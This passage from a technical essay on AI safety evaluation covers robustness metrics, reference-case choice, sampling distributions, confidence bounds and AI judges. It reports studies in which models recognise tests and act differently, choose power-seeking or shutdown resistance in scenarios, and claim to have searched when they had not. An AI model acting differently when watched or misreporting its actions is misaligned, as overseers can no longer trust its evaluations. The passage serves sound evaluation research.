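| Variables | Ball that touches the sides | Cube that reaches 90% of the way to the sides |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.5% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.0000025% | 12% |

The ball misses the corners of the space, where many variables change at once. With 20 variables, a condition that moves each one a quarter of the way to its limit is outside the ball. If the evaluator instead uses the largest single difference as the distance, as we did for the assistants, the safe region is a cube. A cube that reaches every limit fills the whole space, but with 20 variables, one that stops 10% short fills only 12% of it. The choice of distance therefore greatly changes the coverage, even though the two regions look similar in two dimensions.

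These percentages measure volume, not probability. Real use may cluster near the reference case, so that a tiny region contains most of it. Suppose the 20 variables vary independently around the reference case, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one fifth of the distance to its limit. The ball would then contain about 80% of real use, but only about 6% if the standard deviation were three tenths of that distance. The reply is sound, but it requires good evidence of how tightly real use clusters.

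Ben-Haim cannot easily make this reply himself. He insists that an info-gap model implies nothing about which conditions are likely, not even that they are all equally likely. He can therefore reject the table's percentages as a measure of risk, because reading them that way assumes uniform sampling. But he also has no basis for assuming that the truth is probably close to the estimate. An evaluator with records of real use can argue that it is, but those records are information about likelihood, which info-gap is supposed to do without.

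Sniedovich prefers to sample the whole space. In his illustration, an analyst lays a grid of 59 points over the space and counts the points where each option meets its requirement. One option passes at 28 points and the other at 29. These counts give each option's safe share, and they raise the question of likelihood too, since counting every point once gives them all equal weight. Sniedovich suggests unequal weights as a refinement, but then someone has to choose them. A regular grid also becomes impractical with many variables, since testing just two values for each of 20 variables takes more than a million points.

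### Plausibility and sensitivity analysis

In *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) reviewed how ecologists had used info-gap. They were concerned that the results are sensitive to the initial estimate, that the analysis is local, and that users parameterise errors arbitrarily and bring in plausibility ad hoc.

Suppose an analyst finds that a plan can tolerate errors of 40%, and concludes that it is robust because larger errors are implausible. The calculation supports the 40% figure but not the judgement that larger errors are implausible. Hayes and colleagues argue that appeals to plausibility contradict info-gap theory's core premise, so that claims about the wisdom of an analysis "have no logical foundation". Sniedovich reproduces the relevant passages in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*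 (2008), which he later updated.

Keith Hayes had made the point more gently in a 2011 report, which Sniedovich quotes in *The CSIRO Report (Keith Hayes, 2011)*. Hayes wrote that analysts may turn to info-gap because they are reluctant to specify probabilities, and then be disappointed to find that they must specify how plausible different values are. Sniedovich adds that guessing a rough probability distribution may be no harder than guessing a single estimate. He thinks the more useful guess depends on the problem.

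Hayes and colleagues also found that ecologists applied info-gap almost only to errors in a model's parameters. They typically ignored errors in the model's structure and dependence between parameters, which can be just as severe. The rhino analysis, for instance, varied the probabilities and utilities but kept the same four threats.

In the 2011 report, as Sniedovich quotes it, Hayes also wrote that info-gap's greatest strength is to put uncertainty at the forefront of the decision. If the ranking of two options reverses at a low level of robustness, the analyst learns that current knowledge is too weak to choose between them reliably.

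Some users defend info-gap as a sensitivity analysis, a check on how much a conclusion depends on its inputs. Mark Burgman, a co-author of the rhino study, made a similar argument in 2008, which Sniedovich quotes. Burgman wrote that people eventually have to settle on one model and buy the reserve or build the fence. They then want to know how far they can deviate from that model and still meet the requirement.

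The info-gap formula does answer that question. Sniedovich replies that ecologists have promoted info-gap for a different purpose, choosing between options under severe uncertainty. He knows of no paper in conservation biology or applied ecology that uses it expressly to check a decision already made. The record supports him, since even the rhino study has "severe uncertainty" in its title. Burgman's defence is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the larger claim that info-gap can guide choices under severe uncertainty. A sensitivity analysis around a guess cannot show which option will work best if the guess is badly wrong.

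### Which objections apply to AI evaluations

Sniedovich's dilemma about the estimate depends on the claim that info-gap can handle severe uncertainty. An evaluator who reports only that an assistant is safe within 4 units of a reference case doesn't make that claim. The estimate may also be better than info-gap users assume. For example, a developer who is replacing one version of a chatbot with another has records of how people used the old one. But if an assistant is getting access to email for the first time, the reference case may be close to a guess. The dilemma then applies if the developer claims that the assistant will be safe in use.

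The objection about No Man's Land applies to every evaluation that reports a distance, because it follows from the formula used. If the reference case is good, conditions beyond the first failure may be rare in practice, but the distance still provides no information about them. An evaluator can at least report how much of the condition space, or of recorded use, lies within that distance of the reference case.

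The concern about plausibility applies to safety cases too. To conclude "safe in deployment" from "safe within 4 units", a safety case needs a claim about how far deployment will stray from the reference case. A reviewer should ask for evidence for both that claim and the safe distance. Sometimes the developer can enforce a limit on how far deployment strays. For example, if the software ends every conversation at a length of 6, Assistant A never reaches the conditions in which it fails.

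Without such a limit, evidence that real use clusters near the reference case gives little reason to think an assistant is safe from deliberate attacks. Even if only one ordinary conversation in 10,000 is longer than 6, an attacker who knows about Assistant A's weakness can keep the conversation going until the assistant fails.

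## Choosing the reference case and testing how much depends on it

The same system can have a long or a short distance to failure, depending on which reference case the evaluator measures from. The developer usually chooses the reference case, and also wants the result to look good.

### Moving the reference case

Suppose the developer of the two assistants learns that people mostly use them for long research tasks, and so moves the reference case from (2, 2) to (5, 5). Assistant A still fails above a length of 6, so its distance drops from 4 to 1. Assistant B's nearest failure is now at (4, 3), which differs from the reference case by 1 in length and 2 in untrusted text. The straight-line distance is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24, up from 1. If the evaluator uses the largest single difference instead, the distance is 2. B now ranks above A by either measure, although neither assistant has changed.

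A reviewer can ask how far the reference case must move before the ranking flips. If distance is measured by the largest difference, A stays ahead of B for every reference case less than 2.5 units from (2, 2). The two tie at (4.5, 4.5), where both distances are 1.5. A moderate mistake about typical use therefore doesn't change the ranking, but it can reduce B's distance to zero, since a reference case of (3, 2) lies in B's failure set.

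The reviewer can also compare the distances for A and B from all possible reference cases in the square. B has the longer distance from 67.5% of them, and A from the other 32.5%. A developer who prefers A has to explain why typical use falls in the smaller region.

### Candidates for the reference case

The developer's intended use is known before anyone has used the system, and it fits the scope that the safety case already states. However, users may do something else. Intended use is most convincing as a reference case where the software enforces it, for example by ending conversations at a set length.

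Usage logs provide evidence of what people do with a model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had another model write the next reply. The sample left out business customers, software that connects to the model directly, and conversations with attached files. Logs also become outdated. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though changes to system prompts may explain some of that.

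An evaluator who uses the most common use in the logs as the reference case must first decide how to group conversations. "Coding" may be the most common use if it is a single category, but not if the evaluator splits it by programming language.

The median avoids that problem and is not sensitive to a few extreme conversations. With several variables, though, it can describe a case that never occurs. Suppose we plot conversations by length and amount of text, and a third are at (1, 4), a third at (4, 9) and a third at (9, 1). Both medians are 4, but no conversation is at (4, 4).

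The test environment often becomes the reference case by default. Other evaluators can reproduce it exactly, but its builders may have chosen its settings for convenience, and a model may behave differently in it than with real users.

### How a developer could pick a flattering one

A developer who already knows where the failures are can choose a reference case far from them without saying anything false. Assistant A's developer could describe A as a tool for quick questions and measure from (1, 1), which gives A a distance of 5. Assistant B's developer could describe B as a research tool and measure from (6, 6), which gives B a distance of 3 and A a distance of 0.

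A detail of the reference set-up can make a language model look safer than it is. For example, the developer might test with a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) that contains safety reminders customers can delete. Testing only in English, or leaving the riskiest traffic out of the logs, can have the same effect.

A reviewer should ask when the developer fixed the reference case and whether any results existed by then. The reviewer can also compare the reference case with logs, advertising and customer instructions to see whether it matches them. If the developer keeps moving the reference case away from newly found failures from one safety case to the next, it needs to give a reason that doesn't depend on the results.

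*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) borrows pre-registration and the specification curve from psychology and medicine. Pre-registration means publishing the plan before collecting data, and a specification curve shows the result under many reasonable analytic choices. Gringras ran 18 versions of the main analysis and 384 of an exploratory one. After pre-registration, some of the planned questions turned out not to test a safety property, so Gringras added a replacement set and documented the change.

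### How far results move with the set-up

Most research on language models measures how often they fail under different set-ups, not how far the nearest failure is from the reference case. The pass rule connects the two measures by setting the rate at which a set-up counts as a failure. If the rule allows violations in up to 5% of trials, a change that raises the rate from 0% to 6% turns a safe set-up into a failure.

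Rewording the reference request can change whether a model passes. Kim (2026), in *Same Intent, Different Actions*, wrote 52 harmful requests in six Korean forms, including neutral, polite and urgent, and gave them to three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with simulated tools. The smallest model broke no safety rules when the request was neutral, but broke some in 0.6% to 5.8% of trials with each of the other forms. If a 5% rate counted as failure, this model would be one change away from failing with the neutral form as the reference case, and would already fail with the urgent form. The largest model broke rules in 5.1% of neutral trials, 1.9% of polite ones and 15.4% of urgent ones, so the neutral form is not always the safest. Each rate is based on only 156 trials. The models also received a label naming the form, and the effect of urgency was not statistically significant in a follow-up test.

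The system prompt has larger effects. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models with access to tools in settings such as finance and law, where some tool calls were forbidden. It compared a neutral system prompt with one that added safety reminders and one that encouraged tool use. Across the three prompts, the share of trials without a forbidden call varied by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and by 57 for the most sensitive.

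In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) used the same three kinds of prompt with five open models. They took harmful requests that a model had refused in ordinary chat, gave the model matching requests with tools available, and counted how often it made an unsafe tool call.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety reminders | Tool use encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
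| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command-R-7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Mistral looks safer than Llama under the neutral prompt and less safe under the other two. Each percentage comes from at most 128 requests, so small differences mean little. Command-R's low percentages are also less reassuring than they look, because with ordinary wording it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

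The tool requests in this study named specific tools, so both the wording and the available actions differed from the chat version. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change in refusal appears as soon as a tool is visible to the model, before anyone tells it to act. So a chat without tools is a poor reference case for an assistant that will have them.

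Language has a less consistent effect. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes tested two open models in ten languages. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. On privacy, results were worse in English than in several other languages. The institutes ran most tests once. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in all nine language set-ups.

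Models can become less likely to refuse harmful requests over a long conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) simulated a user who kept pressing for harmful help. Nearly all of the models' first replies were safe, but by the eleventh turn only about 45% were. But length alone does not always make a model perform worse. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested factual accuracy and found that one model became more accurate as conversations grew longer, while another became less accurate when the conversation contained misleading statements.

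The same software around a model can have opposite effects on two models' behavior. Gringras tested six models on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, directly and through a program that splits each question into parts. With the program, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy 16.8 percentage points less often and Meta's Llama 4 18.8 points more often. Two other programs changed the average safety score across all models and tests by less than one point each.

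These comparisons make sense only if the scoring stays the same. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that one scoring method labelled 97% of a set of answers unsafe, while another labelled about 12% of them unsafe. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording the instructions to an AI judge shifted the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 points. A new scoring method changes the failure set even if the reference case stays the same, so an evaluator who changes the scoring method and the reference case together cannot tell which one changed the distance.

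### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently with real users, so whether a conversation looks like a test can be treated as a third variable in the condition space. An evaluator whose scenarios all look like tests explores only one side of that space. The nearest failure on that side may be far from the reference case even if the system fails in ordinary deployment at the same length and amount of text.

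Models can often tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a particular file were common clues that a transcript came from a test.

Evaluators can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models and found a signal in each one's internal activity that separated test questions from real users' messages better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it suspected a test. The questions and messages differed in subject and style, which may have made them easier to separate. *Evaluation Awareness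 Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models and found at least three weakly related forms of test recognition.

There is less evidence on how much recognition changes behaviour. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Some results are still hard to interpret. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, according to an explanation quoted by Simon Willison, because the model had often said it was in a test and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in similar real situations.

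OpenAI had a similar problem when its testers planted a tempting shortcut in some difficult computer-security problems for GPT-6 Astra. Astra never tried to take it, although another OpenAI model, Sol, usually did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the set-up was contrived and that in at least half of the trials Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. Its good behaviour may therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave in deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) itself cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

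Starting from real conversations reduces the problem. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, the rates at which it showed signs of recognising a test were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. Evaluators without a developer's logs can use public conversations, but older or borrowed conversations have their own flaws. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that the model family that originally wrote the replies affected whether a transcript looked like a test, even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages.

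A safety case should therefore report how often the model classifies the reference case as a test and how often it classifies real use as one. If the two rates differ widely, the distance measured from the reference case supports a claim only about the test environment.

### Reporting several reference cases

No single candidate is good enough to carry a safety case alone. Measuring from several shows how much the result depends on the choice:

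1. Before testing, write down several reference cases and the reason for each. Include the intended use, at least one case from logs if they exist, and one that the reviewer chooses.
2. Fix the condition space, the distance formula, the pass rule and the scoring method, and use them for every reference case.
3. Measure the distance to failure from each reference case, and say whether each figure is exact, a lower bound or an upper bound.
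4. Report every distance, along with the smallest and the spread. Date and explain any change to the plan.

For the two assistants, the results might look like this, taking the largest single difference as the distance:

| Reference case | Position | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | (2, 2) | 4 | 1 |
| Most common use in logs | (1, 0) | 5 | 2 |
| Median use in logs | (3, 4) | 3 | 1 |
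| Reviewer's choice: long research tasks | (5, 5) | 1 | 2 |
| Smallest | | 1 | 1 |
| Spread | | 1 to 5 | 1 to 2 |

Three of the four cases favour A, but the smallest distance is 1 unit for both assistants. For either one, the developer can claim that no failure lies closer than that to any of these four reference cases. Averaging the distances would give 3.25 for A and 1.5 for B, and would hide A's weakness in long research tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that if reasonable choices reverse a ranking, evaluators report it as sensitive to the test protocol instead of settling on one official order.

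Adding a reference case can lower the smallest distance but never raise it, so a developer has a reason to propose few. The reviewer should therefore choose at least one, and comparing two systems requires using the same set for both. All the reference cases may still be poor guesses, and then Sniedovich's objection applies to each of them.

### When to revise the reference case

Once the system is in use, the developer can compare the reference case with typical use. Suppose the measured distance from the reference case to the nearest failure is r, and typical use is a distance m from the reference case. The distance from typical use to the nearest failure is then at least r − m, because any closer failure would be less than r from the reference case.

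The safety case therefore states the smallest margin it needs, and the developer must revise the reference case and measure again once r − m falls below that margin. If the required margin is 2, Assistant A, whose distance from (2, 2) is 4, can tolerate a drift of 2 units. Assistant B, whose distance is 1, doesn't meet the margin even without drift. If typical use moves to (5, 5), m is 3. The old measurement still guarantees A a distance of at least 1 but guarantees nothing about B, so the developer would have to test B again to find that its distance is now 2.

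The rule works only if r is exact or a lower bound. For most language models, a search gives only an upper bound, so the developer will have to repeat the tests whenever typical use shifts noticeably.

Some changes call for new tests even if typical use has barely changed. A new tool, language or system prompt may add a variable that the original condition space left out. A new version of the model can have a different failure set, so distances measured on the old version may no longer apply.

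The developer should also check its forecasts against real use with the same scoring method. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 and found one large error. They had predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the test environment and the real one rather than from changes in what users asked.

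If a real failure turns up closer to the reference case than the claimed distance, the claim is false. The developer must then withdraw it, even if a new reference case would put the failure further away.

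## Estimating the share of conditions in which a system is safe

An evaluator who estimates the safe share doesn't need a reference case, but does need a sampling distribution, and a poor one can mislead just as badly. The estimate takes five steps:

1. Bound the condition space by listing the variables and setting limits for each.
2. Choose the sampling distribution and write it down before testing.
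3. Draw conditions from it independently, and run the system under each one.
4. Judge every outcome against the safety requirement.
5. Report an interval for the safe share as well as the percentage of tests passed.

The number of trials under each condition changes what the percentage means. Suppose one system fails every time under 1% of conditions and never under the rest, while another fails in 1% of conversations under every condition. With one conversation per condition, both fail about 1% of tests. If the evaluator instead runs 100 conversations per condition and counts a condition as a failure when any of them fails, the first system still fails under 1% of conditions, but the second fails under about 63%.

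The draws also have to be independent. If the evaluator takes ten requests and rewords each one 30 times, the 300 tests provide much less evidence than 300 separate draws, because a request that is harmless in one wording is often harmless in all of them.

### An interval for the failure rate

Suppose the evaluator draws 300 conditions uniformly from the square, and Assistant B fails under 6 of them, or 2%. Another 300 draws might have produced 3 failures, or 10. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, expresses this uncertainty. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to language models. For x failures in n tests, the lower end p₁ and upper end p₂ of a 95% interval satisfy

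P(x or more failures, if the true rate is p₁) = 2.5%

P(x or fewer failures, if the true rate is p₂) = 2.5%.

For 6 failures in 300 tests, the interval for the failure rate runs from 0.7% to 4.3%, which puts the safe share between 95.7% and 99.3%. If the evaluator repeated the whole procedure many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true failure rate. Statisticians call the interval "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures, rather than an approximation.

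The calculation is simpler when no test fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 300 clean tests, the evaluator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This is a one-sided bound. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided interval, which gives about 3.7/n, or 1.2% after 300 clean tests. A safety case should state which version it uses.

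Showing that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high, since a model that answers a billion queries a day would then fail 1,000 times a day. In their safety-case sketch, Buhl and colleagues set a limit of one in ten million per year on the probability of a catastrophe. Showing this by sampling alone would take about 30 million simulated years of use without a catastrophe.

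The evaluator also has to fix the number of tests in advance. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 tests if none fails, 473 if one fails and 628 if two fail. A system whose true failure rate is 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. Suppose its developer responds to each failed batch with a change that doesn't affect the failure rate, then runs another 300 tests. The chance that at least one of ten batches has no failures is about 39%. A safety case should therefore report every batch, including those from earlier versions.

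### When the judge makes mistakes

People can't read millions of conversations, so evaluators often have another AI model judge the outcomes. If the true failure rate is f, the judge catches a fraction s of the failures, and it wrongly flags a fraction u of the safe outcomes, then the measured failure rate is

m = s × f + u × (1 − f).

Assistant B's true failure rate under uniform sampling is 2%. A judge that catches 70% of failures and raises no false alarms would measure 1.4%. A judge that catches every failure but flags 5% of safe outcomes would measure 6.9%. More tests don't correct either error. With 100,000 tests, the interval around 1.4% would run from about 1.33% to 1.47%, which excludes the true rate.

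False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If one outcome in 10,000 is a failure and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, about 99% of its flags are false. People can check the flagged outcomes and discard the false alarms. Missed failures are harder to find because they are scattered among all the outcomes the judge passed.

One way to estimate how many failures the judge misses is to test it on failures that people have already confirmed. If it catches 45 out of 50, its true catch rate is at least 80% by the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. If it then flags nothing in 300 tests, the rate of flagged outcomes is below 1%, so the true failure rate is below 1% ÷ 0.8, or about 1.25%. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%. This assumes that the confirmed failures are no easier to recognise than those in the 300 tests.

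Errors are especially hard to detect when the same model filters the system's output and scores it. In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) use a guardrail model to check each claim as a language model writes it, and the language model rewrites claims that the guardrail flags. They then calculate an upper bound on the average risk of the finished answers, using risk scores from the same guardrail. Harmful text that the guardrail misses therefore passes the filter and also counts as low-risk. The bound is valid for the guardrail's score, but a safety case needs separate evidence that the score matches actual harm.

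A judge should also read the final answer, not just the reasoning before it. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In a coding task, they looked at cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed a security check. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of containing insecure code.

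### Forecasting failures too rare to see in testing

If 900 tests produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.33% under the 3/n rule, or 300 failures in 90,000 queries. The evaluator can learn more from the same 900 queries by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query sent 1,000 times may produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its "elicitation probability". In a small test, these probabilities may all be too low for the behaviour to appear, but a larger set of queries is likely to include some with higher probabilities. Jones and colleagues measure how the largest probabilities grow with the number of queries, then extrapolate to larger numbers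 of queries.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Their method assumes that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Between these two, −ln Q falls by a quarter, so the method assumes that it falls by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in n.

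| One query in | −ln Q | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

The method relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel, partly by analogy with how language models improve with more training. The analogy is loose, so the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

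The researchers tested their forecasting method on misuse with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used small subsets to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would fall within it if the true value were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

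Some forecasts were much further off. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that fell within a factor of ten, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Underestimates are the most dangerous errors because they give the developer false confidence. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the simpler method did so in 72%.

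Jones and colleagues also forecast the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. If the pass rule uses the same threshold, this fraction is the unsafe share. These forecasts were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average. A third forecast, for the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment, was off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. For example, if 10,000 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

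In most of the misuse tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses harmful answers worded differently. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They looked at cases where no query in the small set produced harmful answers more than half the time, but some query in the larger set did. In 75% of those cases, the method predicted that the larger set would contain such a query.

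They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether different system prompts would lead a model to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, which are those where no system prompt in the small set had made the misaligned choice more likely than not.

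All these forecasts assume, as Jones and colleagues state, that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They did not test what happens when this assumption fails. They suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Their largest forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of queries, far fewer than the billions that popular models answer.

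Nazeri and colleagues object that such estimates come with no guarantee of accuracy. The 3/n rule also requires the test to match deployment, but it makes no assumption about how elicitation probabilities are distributed. A developer can use the forecast to decide whether a model needs more testing before release, but should base any claim about the failure rate on the interval.

### What recent certificates cover

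Several research groups have developed ways to certify how often a language model misbehaves. Their certificates bound different quantities, and some apply only to a single prompt.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing prompt distributions. To test safety over several turns of conversation, for example, the user builds a network of potentially harmful questions and links those with similar meanings. A random path through the network becomes a conversation, and the user decides how likely each path is. The program then draws conversations independently and reports a Clopper–Pearson interval. In simulated driving scenes with right turns in rain, the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave safe responses at most 10% of the time.

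Lumos makes the sampling distribution explicit, so a reviewer can read it and change it. The number of draws limits how narrow the interval can be, and the interval applies only to the distribution the user wrote.

BEAVER, the system by Wadhwa and colleagues, bounds the probability that a model's answer to one prompt passes a given check. It follows the possible answers token by token, starting with the most likely. The lower bound is the total probability of the complete answers that have passed. The upper bound also includes the probability of every answer that BEAVER has not yet resolved. The true probability always lies between these bounds, whereas a Clopper–Pearson interval can miss the true value.

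The bounds are still fairly wide. In tests for toxic language on five open models, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds ranged from 22 to 39 percentage points. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, the average probability of a non-toxic answer lay between 3% and 32%, and the calculation took about 595 runs of the model per prompt. The same number of runs would produce about 18 sampled answers of 32 tokens. If 9 of the 18 were safe, the Clopper–Pearson interval would run from 26% to 74%, so BEAVER would give a narrower range for the same computation.

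BEAVER can compute its bounds only for short answers, because the number of possible answers grows very quickly with length. The experiments capped answers at 16 or 32 tokens. BEAVER also needs the model's full next-token probabilities, which outsiders can't get for most commercial models. The bounds apply at temperature 1, where the model samples from those probabilities without altering them.

Wadhwa and colleagues extend the method to many prompts by drawing 300 from a distribution and counting those that are certifiably risky, meaning that the chance of an acceptable answer is below 90%. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, 54 of the 300 toxicity prompts were certifiably risky, so with 95% confidence at least 14% of the distribution is risky. Only 142 prompts were certifiably safe, and BEAVER could not classify the other 104, so the sample could contain anywhere from 54 to 158 risky prompts. The 14%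 figure is good evidence of danger, but the certificate gives no upper limit on the risky share that a developer could use to argue for safety.

The choice of prompts also limits the certificate. For the coding task, Wadhwa and colleagues picked 32 of the 486 code examples in a benchmark and combined them with many adversarial system prompts. The 300 draws from these combinations support a claim about the 32 examples under such system prompts, but not about coding requests in general.

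Nazeri and colleagues also explore the tree of possible answers to one prompt, but they search for harmful ones and add up their probabilities. The total is a lower bound on the chance of harm, so the method can prove that harmful answers are possible but not that they are rare. In one experiment with a small Llama model at temperature 1, they found a lower bound of about four in ten million, while sampling found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 5.2%. The true probability could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. At a temperature of 0.2, the lower bound was about a trillion times smaller.

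| | What it bounds | Over which distribution | How tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Chance of acceptable behaviour | Prompts that the user describes in a program | Narrows as the number of draws grows |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, one prompt | Chance that a short answer passes a check | The model's own answers to that prompt | Average gap of 22 to 39 points for toxicity |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, many prompts | Share of risky prompts, from below | Chosen requests combined with adversarial system prompts | At least 14% when 18% of the sample was risky |
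| Nazeri and colleagues | Chance of harm, from below | The model's own answers to one prompt | Mostly below one in a million |
| Kang and colleagues | Average risk score, from above | Prompts like those in two attack benchmarks | Close to the measured average |

Percentages from different certificates are not comparable because they can measure different things. Chaudhary and colleagues report that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses under adversarial prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues report that, for a model of the same family and size, at least 42% of prompts have more than a 10% chance of causing a leak.

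### No sampling distribution is neutral

Uniform sampling looks like the fair choice for an evaluator who doesn't know how people will use a system. But it's an assumption like any other, and different assumptions can reverse the ranking of the two assistants:

| Sampling distribution | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the whole square | 60% | 98% |
| Uniform, with length capped at 6 | 100% | 96.7% |
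| 90% of use where both variables are at most 4, and 10% elsewhere | 95.2% | 88.75% |
| Uniform over the square of the length | 36% | 98.6% |

With length capped at 6, the space has an area of 60. Assistant A never fails in it, and Assistant B fails in an area of 2, or 3.3% of the space. A's safe share of 100% is misleading unless the software enforces the cap.

In the usage-weighted case, 90% of conversations are spread evenly over a small square with an area of 16, and the other 10% are spread evenly over the remaining area of 84. B fails in an area of 2, all inside the small square, so its failure rate is 0.9 × 2/16, or 11.25%. A fails in an area of 40, all outside the square, so its failure rate is 0.1 × 40/84, or about 4.8%. B has the higher failure rate because its failures occur where people use the assistant most.

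The last row illustrates an objection that philosophers of probability have made since the nineteenth century to the principle of insufficient reason. This principle, associated with Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Suppose an evaluator knows nothing about how long conversations will be, so treats all lengths from 0 to 10 as equally likely. A colleague describes the same conversations by their computing cost, which grows with the square of the length, and treats all costs from 0 to 100 as equally likely. The evaluator gives a 60% chance to lengths of 6 or less. The colleague gives the same conversations, which have costs of 36 or less, a 36% chance. Both have the same information, so a uniform distribution reflects the choice of scale as well as ignorance.

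Uniform sampling of the square also assumes that length and untrusted text are unrelated. If the amount of untrusted text were always half the conversation's length, B would fail in every conversation of length 3 to 4. B's safe share would then be 90%, while A's would stay at 60%.

### Evidence from water planning

Water planners have examined these assumptions because they often have to compare policies without agreed probabilities for future droughts. The DMDU Society's *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020) explains that planners usually treat all scenarios as equally likely at first, then discuss with the people affected which ones matter. This is a reasonable way to find which conditions cause trouble, but it doesn't justify using the resulting percentage to estimate how often trouble will occur.

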